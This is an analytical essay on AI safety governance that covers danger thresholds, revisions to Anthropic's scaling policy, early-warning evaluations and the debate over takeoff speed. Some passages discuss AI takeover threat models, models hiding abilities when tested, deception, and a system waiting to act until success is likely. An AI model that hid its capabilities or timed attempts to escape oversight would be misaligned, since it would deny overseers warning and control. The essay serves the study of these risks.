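Help with known biological weapons meets all five. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. Constant advice from an expert, with pictures and video, might make up for a novice's lack of skill, and a model that could give the same advice would give it to everyone with access. COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, so the possible damage is large enough. The safeguards are hard because a developer must stop users from tricking the model into helping and stop thieves from taking its weights. Karnofsky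 sets the tripwire where a model can advise a college-educated person with no relevant experience as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of success.

Fraud may not meet the third condition. After the first incidents, banks would probably spend more on detecting it, perhaps using the same AI, and so limit the damage.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For known weapons, a model would guide amateurs through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Easier tests serve as rule-out tests, because a model that fails a necessary part of the task would also fail the whole task. A model that passes the limit eval might still do no harm in practice, but no better test would be left, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model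 is dangerous. The Massachusetts trial with 153 novices was close to a limit eval. It showed that the method's main weakness is delay, because newer models had replaced the tested ones by the time the results came out.

A list of tripwires also reflects what its author expected. Karnofsky included two for cyberattacks but thought the case for them was probably weaker than for some of the others. NotPetya, the attack he used as a yardstick, cost about 10 billion dollars in 2017, and in many years nothing comparable happens. Yet Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. None covers hacking, so the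 company's best-known decision to withhold a model came from its general judgement of the risk.

Human-level AI, where many people would put the line, is a poor choice because a system can do a job without all the skills that people bring to it. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably had worse intuition about positions than their opponents, and won by searching through far more moves. Go programs outplayed the best professionals despite a blind spot that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. The first system able to do some dangerous job will probably be far better than people at parts of it and worse at many other things, so a missing human skill is reassuring only if the system needs that skill to do harm.

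A system that matches human ability might still not pose some dangers. For example, one that is exactly as good, slow and expensive as a single human researcher would speed up research no more than one extra employee would. Karnofsky mostly compares models with a human expert in a particular role, which avoids much of this problem.

### What a fixed line can and can't do

A company can set limits before it has a finished model to sell. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that the first goal of these policies was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by making launches depend on them. This seems to have worked. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its own rules led it to build more accurate filters for dangerous biology questions, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

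Anthropic also hoped that a threshold would give everyone the same signal to act. When a model crossed one, the company would show its evidence to competitors and governments and persuade them to require the same safeguards. It says this mostly didn't happen.

Part of the trouble is vague wording. Karnofsky noted that OpenAI's early framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's to "significantly enabling a non-expert". Two careful testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model fits such a phrase. This matters a great deal once models pass the easy tests, since a model that fails even those is below the threshold on any reading.

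The exact position of a danger threshold is partly arbitrary, and a company whose model is near it has a strong motive to argue that the model falls below it.

### Limits on risk

Koessler and colleagues would instead start from a limit on harm, called a risk threshold. It uses the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, so a company can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. A company that sets capability thresholds separately for each field may unknowingly accept far more risk in one than in another. A risk threshold also lets the company choose its safeguards, so a regulator needn't prescribe measures that may soon be out of date.

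The invented example of 200 criminal groups shows how a limit on risk becomes a limit on ability. With ordinary tools, 2% of their attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim 10 million dollars. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 20 million dollars of expected harm a year. If every group can use the model, it reaches the limit when it raises their success rate to 3%. If only 20 groups can use it, it reaches the limit when it raises those groups' success rate to 12%.

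For the invented 32-step attack, those success rates correspond to index scores of about 150.8 and 153.4. At 15 points a year, a tenfold error about who has access would therefore misplace the threshold by only about two months. If the success rate rose along a much shallower curve, with a slope of 0.05 per index point, the same error would misplace the threshold by 30 points, or two years. Thresholds therefore suit abilities that arrive quickly. For an ability that grows slowly, safeguards that increase step by step make more sense than a single threshold.

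Risk estimates are still very unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues concede. Estimating the risk from cyberattacks requires multiplying at least four numbers: how many groups would try, what share of them get access to the model, how much it improves their chances, and how much each successful attack costs. If each number could independently be three times too high or too low, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. If the estimate were $10 million, the true figure could then be anywhere from about $1 million to $90 million, so the estimate couldn't show whether the risk exceeds a limit of $20 million.

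The method also gives companies an incentive to make optimistic estimates. A company that lowered each of the four numbers by 30% would report only 24% of the risk, and an outsider would find it hard to prove any single number wrong. Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for AI's benefits, which is a political question. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

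Other industries often combine a hard limit with a graded duty. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Between that and a lower limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. If a filter cost an AI company 3 million dollars a year and prevented 2 million dollars of harm, the company would probably have to install it. It wouldn't have to if the filter cost 200 million. Unlike a single threshold, this rule gives a developer a reason to make a model safer even when it is already well below the upper limit. Critics call the approach vague and say it can stifle innovation.

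### When to test, and how early to act

Thorough tests of dangerous abilities are slow and expensive, so developers need a cheaper way to decide when to run them, and general measures are well suited to this. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

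Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only as a first filter. A fixed compute threshold also becomes less meaningful as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a model that took 10^25 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. The EU's threshold will still cover the leading models, whose training compute keeps growing, but a small open model could match the earlier model's abilities while staying well below the threshold.

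Anthropic's earlier policies used effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. From October 2024, the company had to carry out a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made to a model after its main training. If each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, a fourfold increase adds about nine points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

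A lot can change in nine points. In the invented 32-step attack, a model that scores 150 succeeds less than 2% of the time, and one that scores 159 succeeds 49% of the time. The developer therefore needs a margin:

alert level = threshold − largest gain expected between tests − measurement error.

Google DeepMind has called such an early-warning level an alert threshold. Suppose the real threshold is a success rate of about 20% on the whole attack, which models reach at an index score of 155. If scores rise nine points between tests and the measurement error is three points, the alert level is 143. At that score, a model completes the whole attack only about once in a million attempts, so testing the whole attack would be useless as a warning. But the model already completes single steps 65% of the time, so the developer could set the alert at that rate and test single steps instead. Safeguards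 may then come almost ten months before they are needed.

This works only if the developer knows roughly how the easy test relates to the dangerous ability. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin in effective compute, or about 12 index points. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of policy changes that its 2024 tests in one field were not designed to establish this margin, because it had no method to make confident predictions. It relied on rough estimates and considered the danger minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale. Some of the tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in steps or keeping the best of several attempts, so they may have understated the models' abilities.

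The Firefox exploit rate rose from 9% to 71% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's general index rose by less than three points. A margin of nine or 12 points would easily have been wide enough to include that jump, but nobody knew beforehand where on the index it would happen.

Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish a general risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy sets no fixed multiple of compute, so it can take account of a model that improves through better tools or training methods. But the company now decides for itself when a gain is big enough to count.

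### How Anthropic's thresholds became ambiguous

Anthropic has tried both approaches, so its policy is the best available test of them. The first version, from September 2023, tied groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels to particular abilities. The company described the second and third levels in detail and left the fourth and higher ones largely undefined. The PC Gamer article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

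The thresholds and the safeguards attached to them changed often:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to self-replicate leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | The threshold for automated research becomes two thresholds |
| May 2025 | The third level's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders or those working for a state |
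| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity |
| May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
| July 2026 | The research threshold no longer applies if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI greatly speeds up research |

The 2024 and 2025 versions filled some gaps by adding thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic also gave reasons for the looser rules. For example, it had set the self-replication threshold before it understood the threat well, and later decided that this level of ability didn't require stronger safeguards.

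But several changes came when a model was close to a threshold. Anthropic changed its security standard in the same month that the standard first took effect. It made the clarification about productivity five days before it announced Mythos Preview, and staff who used that model thought it had made them about four times as productive. If those estimates were right, the model would have crossed the threshold under the interpretation that Anthropic ruled out. The interpretation it kept was the more natural one, since the text already referred to AI progress. Still, a company that interprets its own rules will always face the suspicion that it is interpreting them in its own favor.

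A practical drawback of the July change is that a shortage of chips could now keep the threshold from applying, just as it could hide AI's contribution when Anthropic compares slopes on its index. Anthropic's reason for the change is that a steady trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration.

By early 2026 the company was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. In version 3.0, published that February, it wrote that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

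A test for danger becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and that every dangerous model passes the test. If only 10% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 91%. If 90% of them pass, it rises only to 53%. A failure would rule out danger in both cases, but in the second there is only a 5% chance that the model fails.

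Anthropic added the safeguards despite the ambiguity. This protected its own products, but the company had a weak case for asking others to do the same because it could not say that its models were definitely dangerous. The threshold required a yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic had only graded evidence.

### Version 3.0 and its critics

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept capability thresholds but made them less decisive. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each threshold, the industry recommendations call for a strong argument from the developer that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, instead of a fixed list of controls. The policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as targets, not hard commitments.

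The main new tool is the risk report, which covers the models' abilities and tendencies, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place. It must also assess whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. In Anthropic's August 2026 report, the section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, most of them with verbal grades such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a report can express degrees of danger that a threshold hides, but a reader can't tell from the word "low" alone how much risk would have stopped the company.

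Comparisons with other companies make this harder. Suppose five firms offer equally capable models, and any one of them alone would add $60 million of expected harm a year. Once four are on sale, the fifth adds almost no harm, and each firm can say this about its own model. Anthropic's policy requires the company to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what others are doing, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

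Version 3.0 also ended the unconditional promise to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its announcement adds that some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels may be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organisation RAND says the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

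Karnofsky supported the change. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its word, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on, which made future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin made a similar criticism in the autumn, objecting that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about the risk.

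*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, takes a middle position. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It values the risk reports, though they still rely largely on the company's own account, and fears that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

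The critics are right that Anthropic made two separate changes at once. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to write fuller risk reports, but not to drop the promise to pause, because a company could instead promise to pause whenever it could not make a strong case that a model was safe. When test results are ambiguous, that rule would be stricter than a threshold. Anthropic dropped the promise because of competition, and that argument would still apply if its tests were perfect.

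The policy still contains two promises to delay, both limited to models above the research threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The first condition will rarely hold. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

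### A threshold crossed on a forecast

That month the research threshold got its first real test. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 10 November, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. The system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says this model has probably not met the threshold, but Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

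It is sensible to base a rule about acceleration on forecasts, because measurements arrive late. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic acknowledged, in an earlier version of the filing, that it had not always noticed faster progress immediately. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that the company observes "or expects".

The requirements triggered by crossing the threshold are less clear. The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model above the research threshold and its public version omits important information. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 hasn't, it is unclear whether any existing model would trigger a review without a request from the Trust.

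Anthropic chose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how people build and govern it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the essay announced a delay of at least six weeks before the company trains its next generation of models, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. At the usual pace, the index rises by less than two points in six weeks.

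He also asked for laws that would require risk assessments before training and let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. This would take the final decision in unclear cases away from the company that wants to sell the model. The regulator would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate choice to decide this.

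## Does smooth progress mean a slow takeoff with ample warning?

A delay like Amodei's, or a regulator's power to stop a training run, is useful only if people can tell in time that they need it. How much time they get depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The steady rise of capability indices suggests that takeoff will be slow and easy to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think the steady rise should not reassure anyone. Gradualists disagree, and expect AI to improve without sudden jumps, which would give people a chance to learn from weaker systems first.

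### A threshold on a smooth curve

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in If Anyone Builds It that METR's time horizons have followed a fairly smooth exponential curve, but they deny that the consequences must also be smooth. They think intelligence may have a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Their evidence is the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans built cities and rockets. Nobody knows exactly what made the difference, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold.

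Their main conclusion doesn't depend on thresholds. They argue that AI will destroy humanity if it keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, however long that takes. Thresholds make the problem more urgent, because people who wait until AI slightly outperforms humans at everything may have very little time left. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI could get out of control once it can automate all AI research. This could happen quietly inside a company, with no earlier accident to alert the public.

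### Humans and chimpanzees

AI models have already grown by far more than the roughly fourfold difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and ours. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4, released four years later, at 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or about five fourfold increases in a row. The models improved enormously, but no runaway process began, so a fourfold increase in size isn't enough by itself. It would have to happen at the right point, and we can't tell from the comparison with chimpanzees where that is.

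The index might not show it either. Quadrupling both a model's size and its training data takes about 16 times as much computing power, which is four doublings. If each doubling adds 4.5 index points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for gains in efficiency, the index rises 18 points, or a little over a year of ordinary progress.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that evolution didn't select for engineering ability. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) both make this point. Evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, and early humans may not have been much better at that than their relatives. If chimpanzees had been selected for science and engineering, animals with brains of that size might have become engineers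 only somewhat worse than humans. AI companies do select for useful work, so they should get useful systems well before they get brilliant ones.

Culture may also explain much of the gap. Suppose each generation adds one discovery and passes on a fixed share of what it knows. Knowledge then levels off at two discoveries if the share is 50%, ten if it is 90%, and a hundred if it is 99%. Slightly better communication could therefore greatly increase what a group achieves while each member's intelligence hardly changes. This is a real threshold effect, but AI may already have passed the threshold, because models train on centuries of human writing. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes the human jump to causes specific to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, but they suspect there are others.

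Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, criticises Christiano's answer, though he says his own analysis moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A later discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, suggests that the two sides disagree about whether AI developers are overlooking simple, powerful changes. Some fairly simple changes must have made our ancestors better at accumulating culture, since evolution found them. One company could leap ahead by finding a similar change that others had missed, but if developers try everything simple as soon as they can, progress should come in smaller steps. Reasoning models are the closest recent example of such a change. They probably helped to double the pace of gains on the ECI, but o1 beat the previous record by only 6 points, or about five months of progress at the new pace.

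The comparison shows that a small physical change can have huge effects, but it is weak evidence that AI is near a point where this will happen.

### Why gradualists expect systems in between

Christiano argues that before AI becomes incredibly powerful, it will be very powerful. Most technologies combine many small inventions, and a version that lacks one or two of them usually still works, but less well. When the rewards are large, somebody will build and sell the worse version first.

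The argument is weaker for a technology that few people are working on, as with early aircraft, because a small team can make several advances before anyone else notices. This exception doesn't apply to AI, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. The argument is also weaker for a technology that doesn't work until every part is in place. The usual example is the atomic bomb, though this is disputed. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer says the bomb arrived suddenly partly because uranium and plutonium were so hard to produce, and not only because of the physics of a chain reaction. Another replies that anyone can make a sudden advance look gradual by choosing a convenient measure and period.

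History gives some support to the gradualists. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* found jumps worth at least ten years in 20 of 38 trends, and at least a century in 15. These shares are high because the researchers picked cases where they suspected a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a stricter check confirmed a third of those, the share would be 8%.

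These figures are little help in judging the jumps that matter most here, because small jumps in AI can be dangerous even if large jumps are rare in the history of technology. At 15 index points a year, a jump worth ten years of progress would be 150 points, six times the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But in the invented 32-step attack, a model that gained 10 points at once could go from rarely succeeding to succeeding more than half the time, and AI Impacts would count that as eight months of progress.

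AI Impacts also considers the worry that a company can run a vast number of copies of a new model as soon as it is trained. It replies that the copies mostly replace slightly worse software, as when a new audio player replaces an old one on millions of computers. Copying therefore makes an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one. This is a good answer as long as the previous model was nearly as capable and already in wide use.

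### Continuous progress can still be fast

Progress can be continuous, with no sudden breaks, and still be fast. Scott Alexander's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep to ski down. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the post describes, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

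Even the "slow" takeoff that gradualists expect would be very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, a rate at which it takes about 23 years to double.

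Christiano also argues that a slower takeoff means faster progress before superintelligence, because moderately powerful AI would already be speeding it up. In their debate, he and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed much more about the years before superintelligence than about what would happen after it.

Christiano isn't certain of a slow takeoff either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast one at about a third. He later lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, notes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Christiano had said in 2022 he might raise this probability to 50% if he lost.

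The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose review of the book prompted Bensinger's reply, is another gradualist who expects rapid change. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at the current rate. He puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10% to 20%. Evidence so far suggests that the feedback loop in AI research is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration, though it is probably getting stronger.

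### Learning from weaker systems

MacAskill thinks the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence is crucial because people could use large amounts of AI labour for alignment, making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Humans would align a modest system, which would then help to align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Clara Collier says in *More Was Possible*, her review of the same book, that continuous progress gives people more than one attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity will get only one, which she thinks makes sense only if there is a radical break between today's systems and superintelligence. She also notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it has spent years in between.

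If progress is continuous, there should be systems that try to deceive their developers but do it badly. Developers could test every new model for deception, see the problem growing, and slow down before it became dangerous.

Bensinger replies with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. His army grows smoothly, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup. Tests of his loyalty before that day may reveal little about what he will do afterward. Bensinger thinks lessons from weaker AI are of some use but not enough, and says a slow takeoff improves our chances about as much as falling off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

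Much depends on whether systems act before they are likely to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the average number of failures before the first success is

(1 − s) / s.

Even if a system's ability grows smoothly, how much warning people get depends on when it acts. A system that tries something dangerous whenever it has a 2% chance of success will fail 49 times on average before it succeeds, which gives people plenty of warning. If it waits until its chance is 90%, it will probably succeed on the first try, and people will get no warning from failed attempts.

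Current models often act clumsily and get caught. This supports the gradualists for now, but a system that understood its situation better might wait until it was less likely to be caught. Collier's objection is therefore strong against the claim that disaster is certain, since failures of weak systems should teach developers at least something, but weaker against the claim that the risk is high. MacAskill himself wants measures to slow an intelligence explosion, and calls the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important".

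### How the speed depends on the measure

People can agree about every event in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was fast. The table describes a hypothetical year in which the index rises by 15 points and the time horizon doubles every five points. The attack is the same 32-step one as before, and the danger thresholds are at 152, 157 and 162.

| Measure | Start of the year | End of the year |
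|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 150 | 165 |
| Time horizon | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Success rate of the 32-step attack | 2% | 81% |
| Danger thresholds crossed | 0 | 3 |

The index rises by the same amount as it did the year before, but a safety team faces a new threshold every four months and has to test models and prepare safeguards for each one.

The team also won't know exactly where the thresholds are. If each threshold's position is uncertain by 10 points either way, its date is uncertain by eight months either way. The team could then expect two thresholds five points apart to arrive in the wrong order. The next table shows how these times change if AI research accelerates as much as MacAskill expects.

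| Pace of the index | Time between thresholds 5 points apart | Uncertainty in the date if the position is uncertain by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months | 8 months either way |
| 45 points a year (three years of progress in one) | 6 weeks | 12 weeks either way |
| 75 points a year (five years of progress in one) | 3 to 4 weeks | 7 weeks either way |

As progress speeds up, the uncertainty in the dates and the team's time to prepare shrink by the same factor, so the smaller uncertainty doesn't help the team.

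The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff as the time between milestones, which range from AI that can take over the coding at an AI company to AI that far outperforms the best people at every mental task. This time is more useful for planning than an index score, but estimates of it depend on where the milestones fall on the index. Suppose the best estimate puts two milestones 20 points apart, or 16 months at the usual pace. If each could be 10 points higher or lower, the gap could be anything from zero to 32 months.

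Christiano's definition uses economic output, which governments already measure. But output is noisy, and *What role should evolutionary analogies play* points out that it can be hard to tell a real break in the trend from random variation. Applying his test also takes years, because the economy has to double first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objects to using GDP for a different reason. He cares most about the date when people lose the ability to change course, which could come before economic growth speeds up. If a government came to depend on AI systems it could no longer safely switch off, GDP that year might still look normal. This definition is the closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest to use, because nobody can read the date off a graph and people may recognise it only after it has passed.

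### What counts as a warning

A rising index gives governments a broad warning and a reason to prepare, and they can use it to estimate roughly when models will cross danger thresholds. But the index rises in safe years as well as dangerous ones, so a company can't use it to decide when to stop.

Weaker versions of a dangerous ability are more useful as warnings. How much warning time they give depends on how steeply the ability improves. The table assumes that the index rises 15 points a year and that an ability becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate.

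| Ability | Slope per index point | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented contest from earlier | 0.2 | 18 months | 9 months |
| Copying a model onto another computer (Palisade) | 0.28 | 13 months | 6 months |
| Full Firefox exploit (Anthropic) | 1.5 | 2½ months | 5 weeks |

The Firefox slope is a rough estimate, but it shows that a weaker version may give almost no warning. Two and a half months is about the usual gap between major models, so a company might never see the ability at an intermediate level. If progress were three times as fast, even the 18 months in the first row would shrink to six.

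Noticing an ability this early also takes a lot of testing. A tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the success rate is 1%, but only 29 when it is 10%. With ten attempts, the number AISI gave Mythos Preview on its simulated network, an ability that works 1% of the time would go unnoticed about nine times out of ten. Testing each step separately would usually reveal progress sooner, but more testing doesn't help if a model can recognise the test and hide what it can do.

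The company will use up some of this lead time running the tests, agreeing on what the results mean and putting safeguards in place. A trial as long as the eight-month one with laboratory novices would finish just in time if an ability took nine months to go from 10% to 50%, but far too late if it took five weeks.

Actual incidents persuade people more than test scores do, but they come last. They are useful as warnings only if the first ones are small enough to survive. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise were that small, so AI development has already produced some warning shots. Automated research might still give none, because it could speed up without harming anyone outside the company.

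A warning also helps only if people act on it. OpenAI had a warning some weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but it resumed training after making fixes that failed within days.
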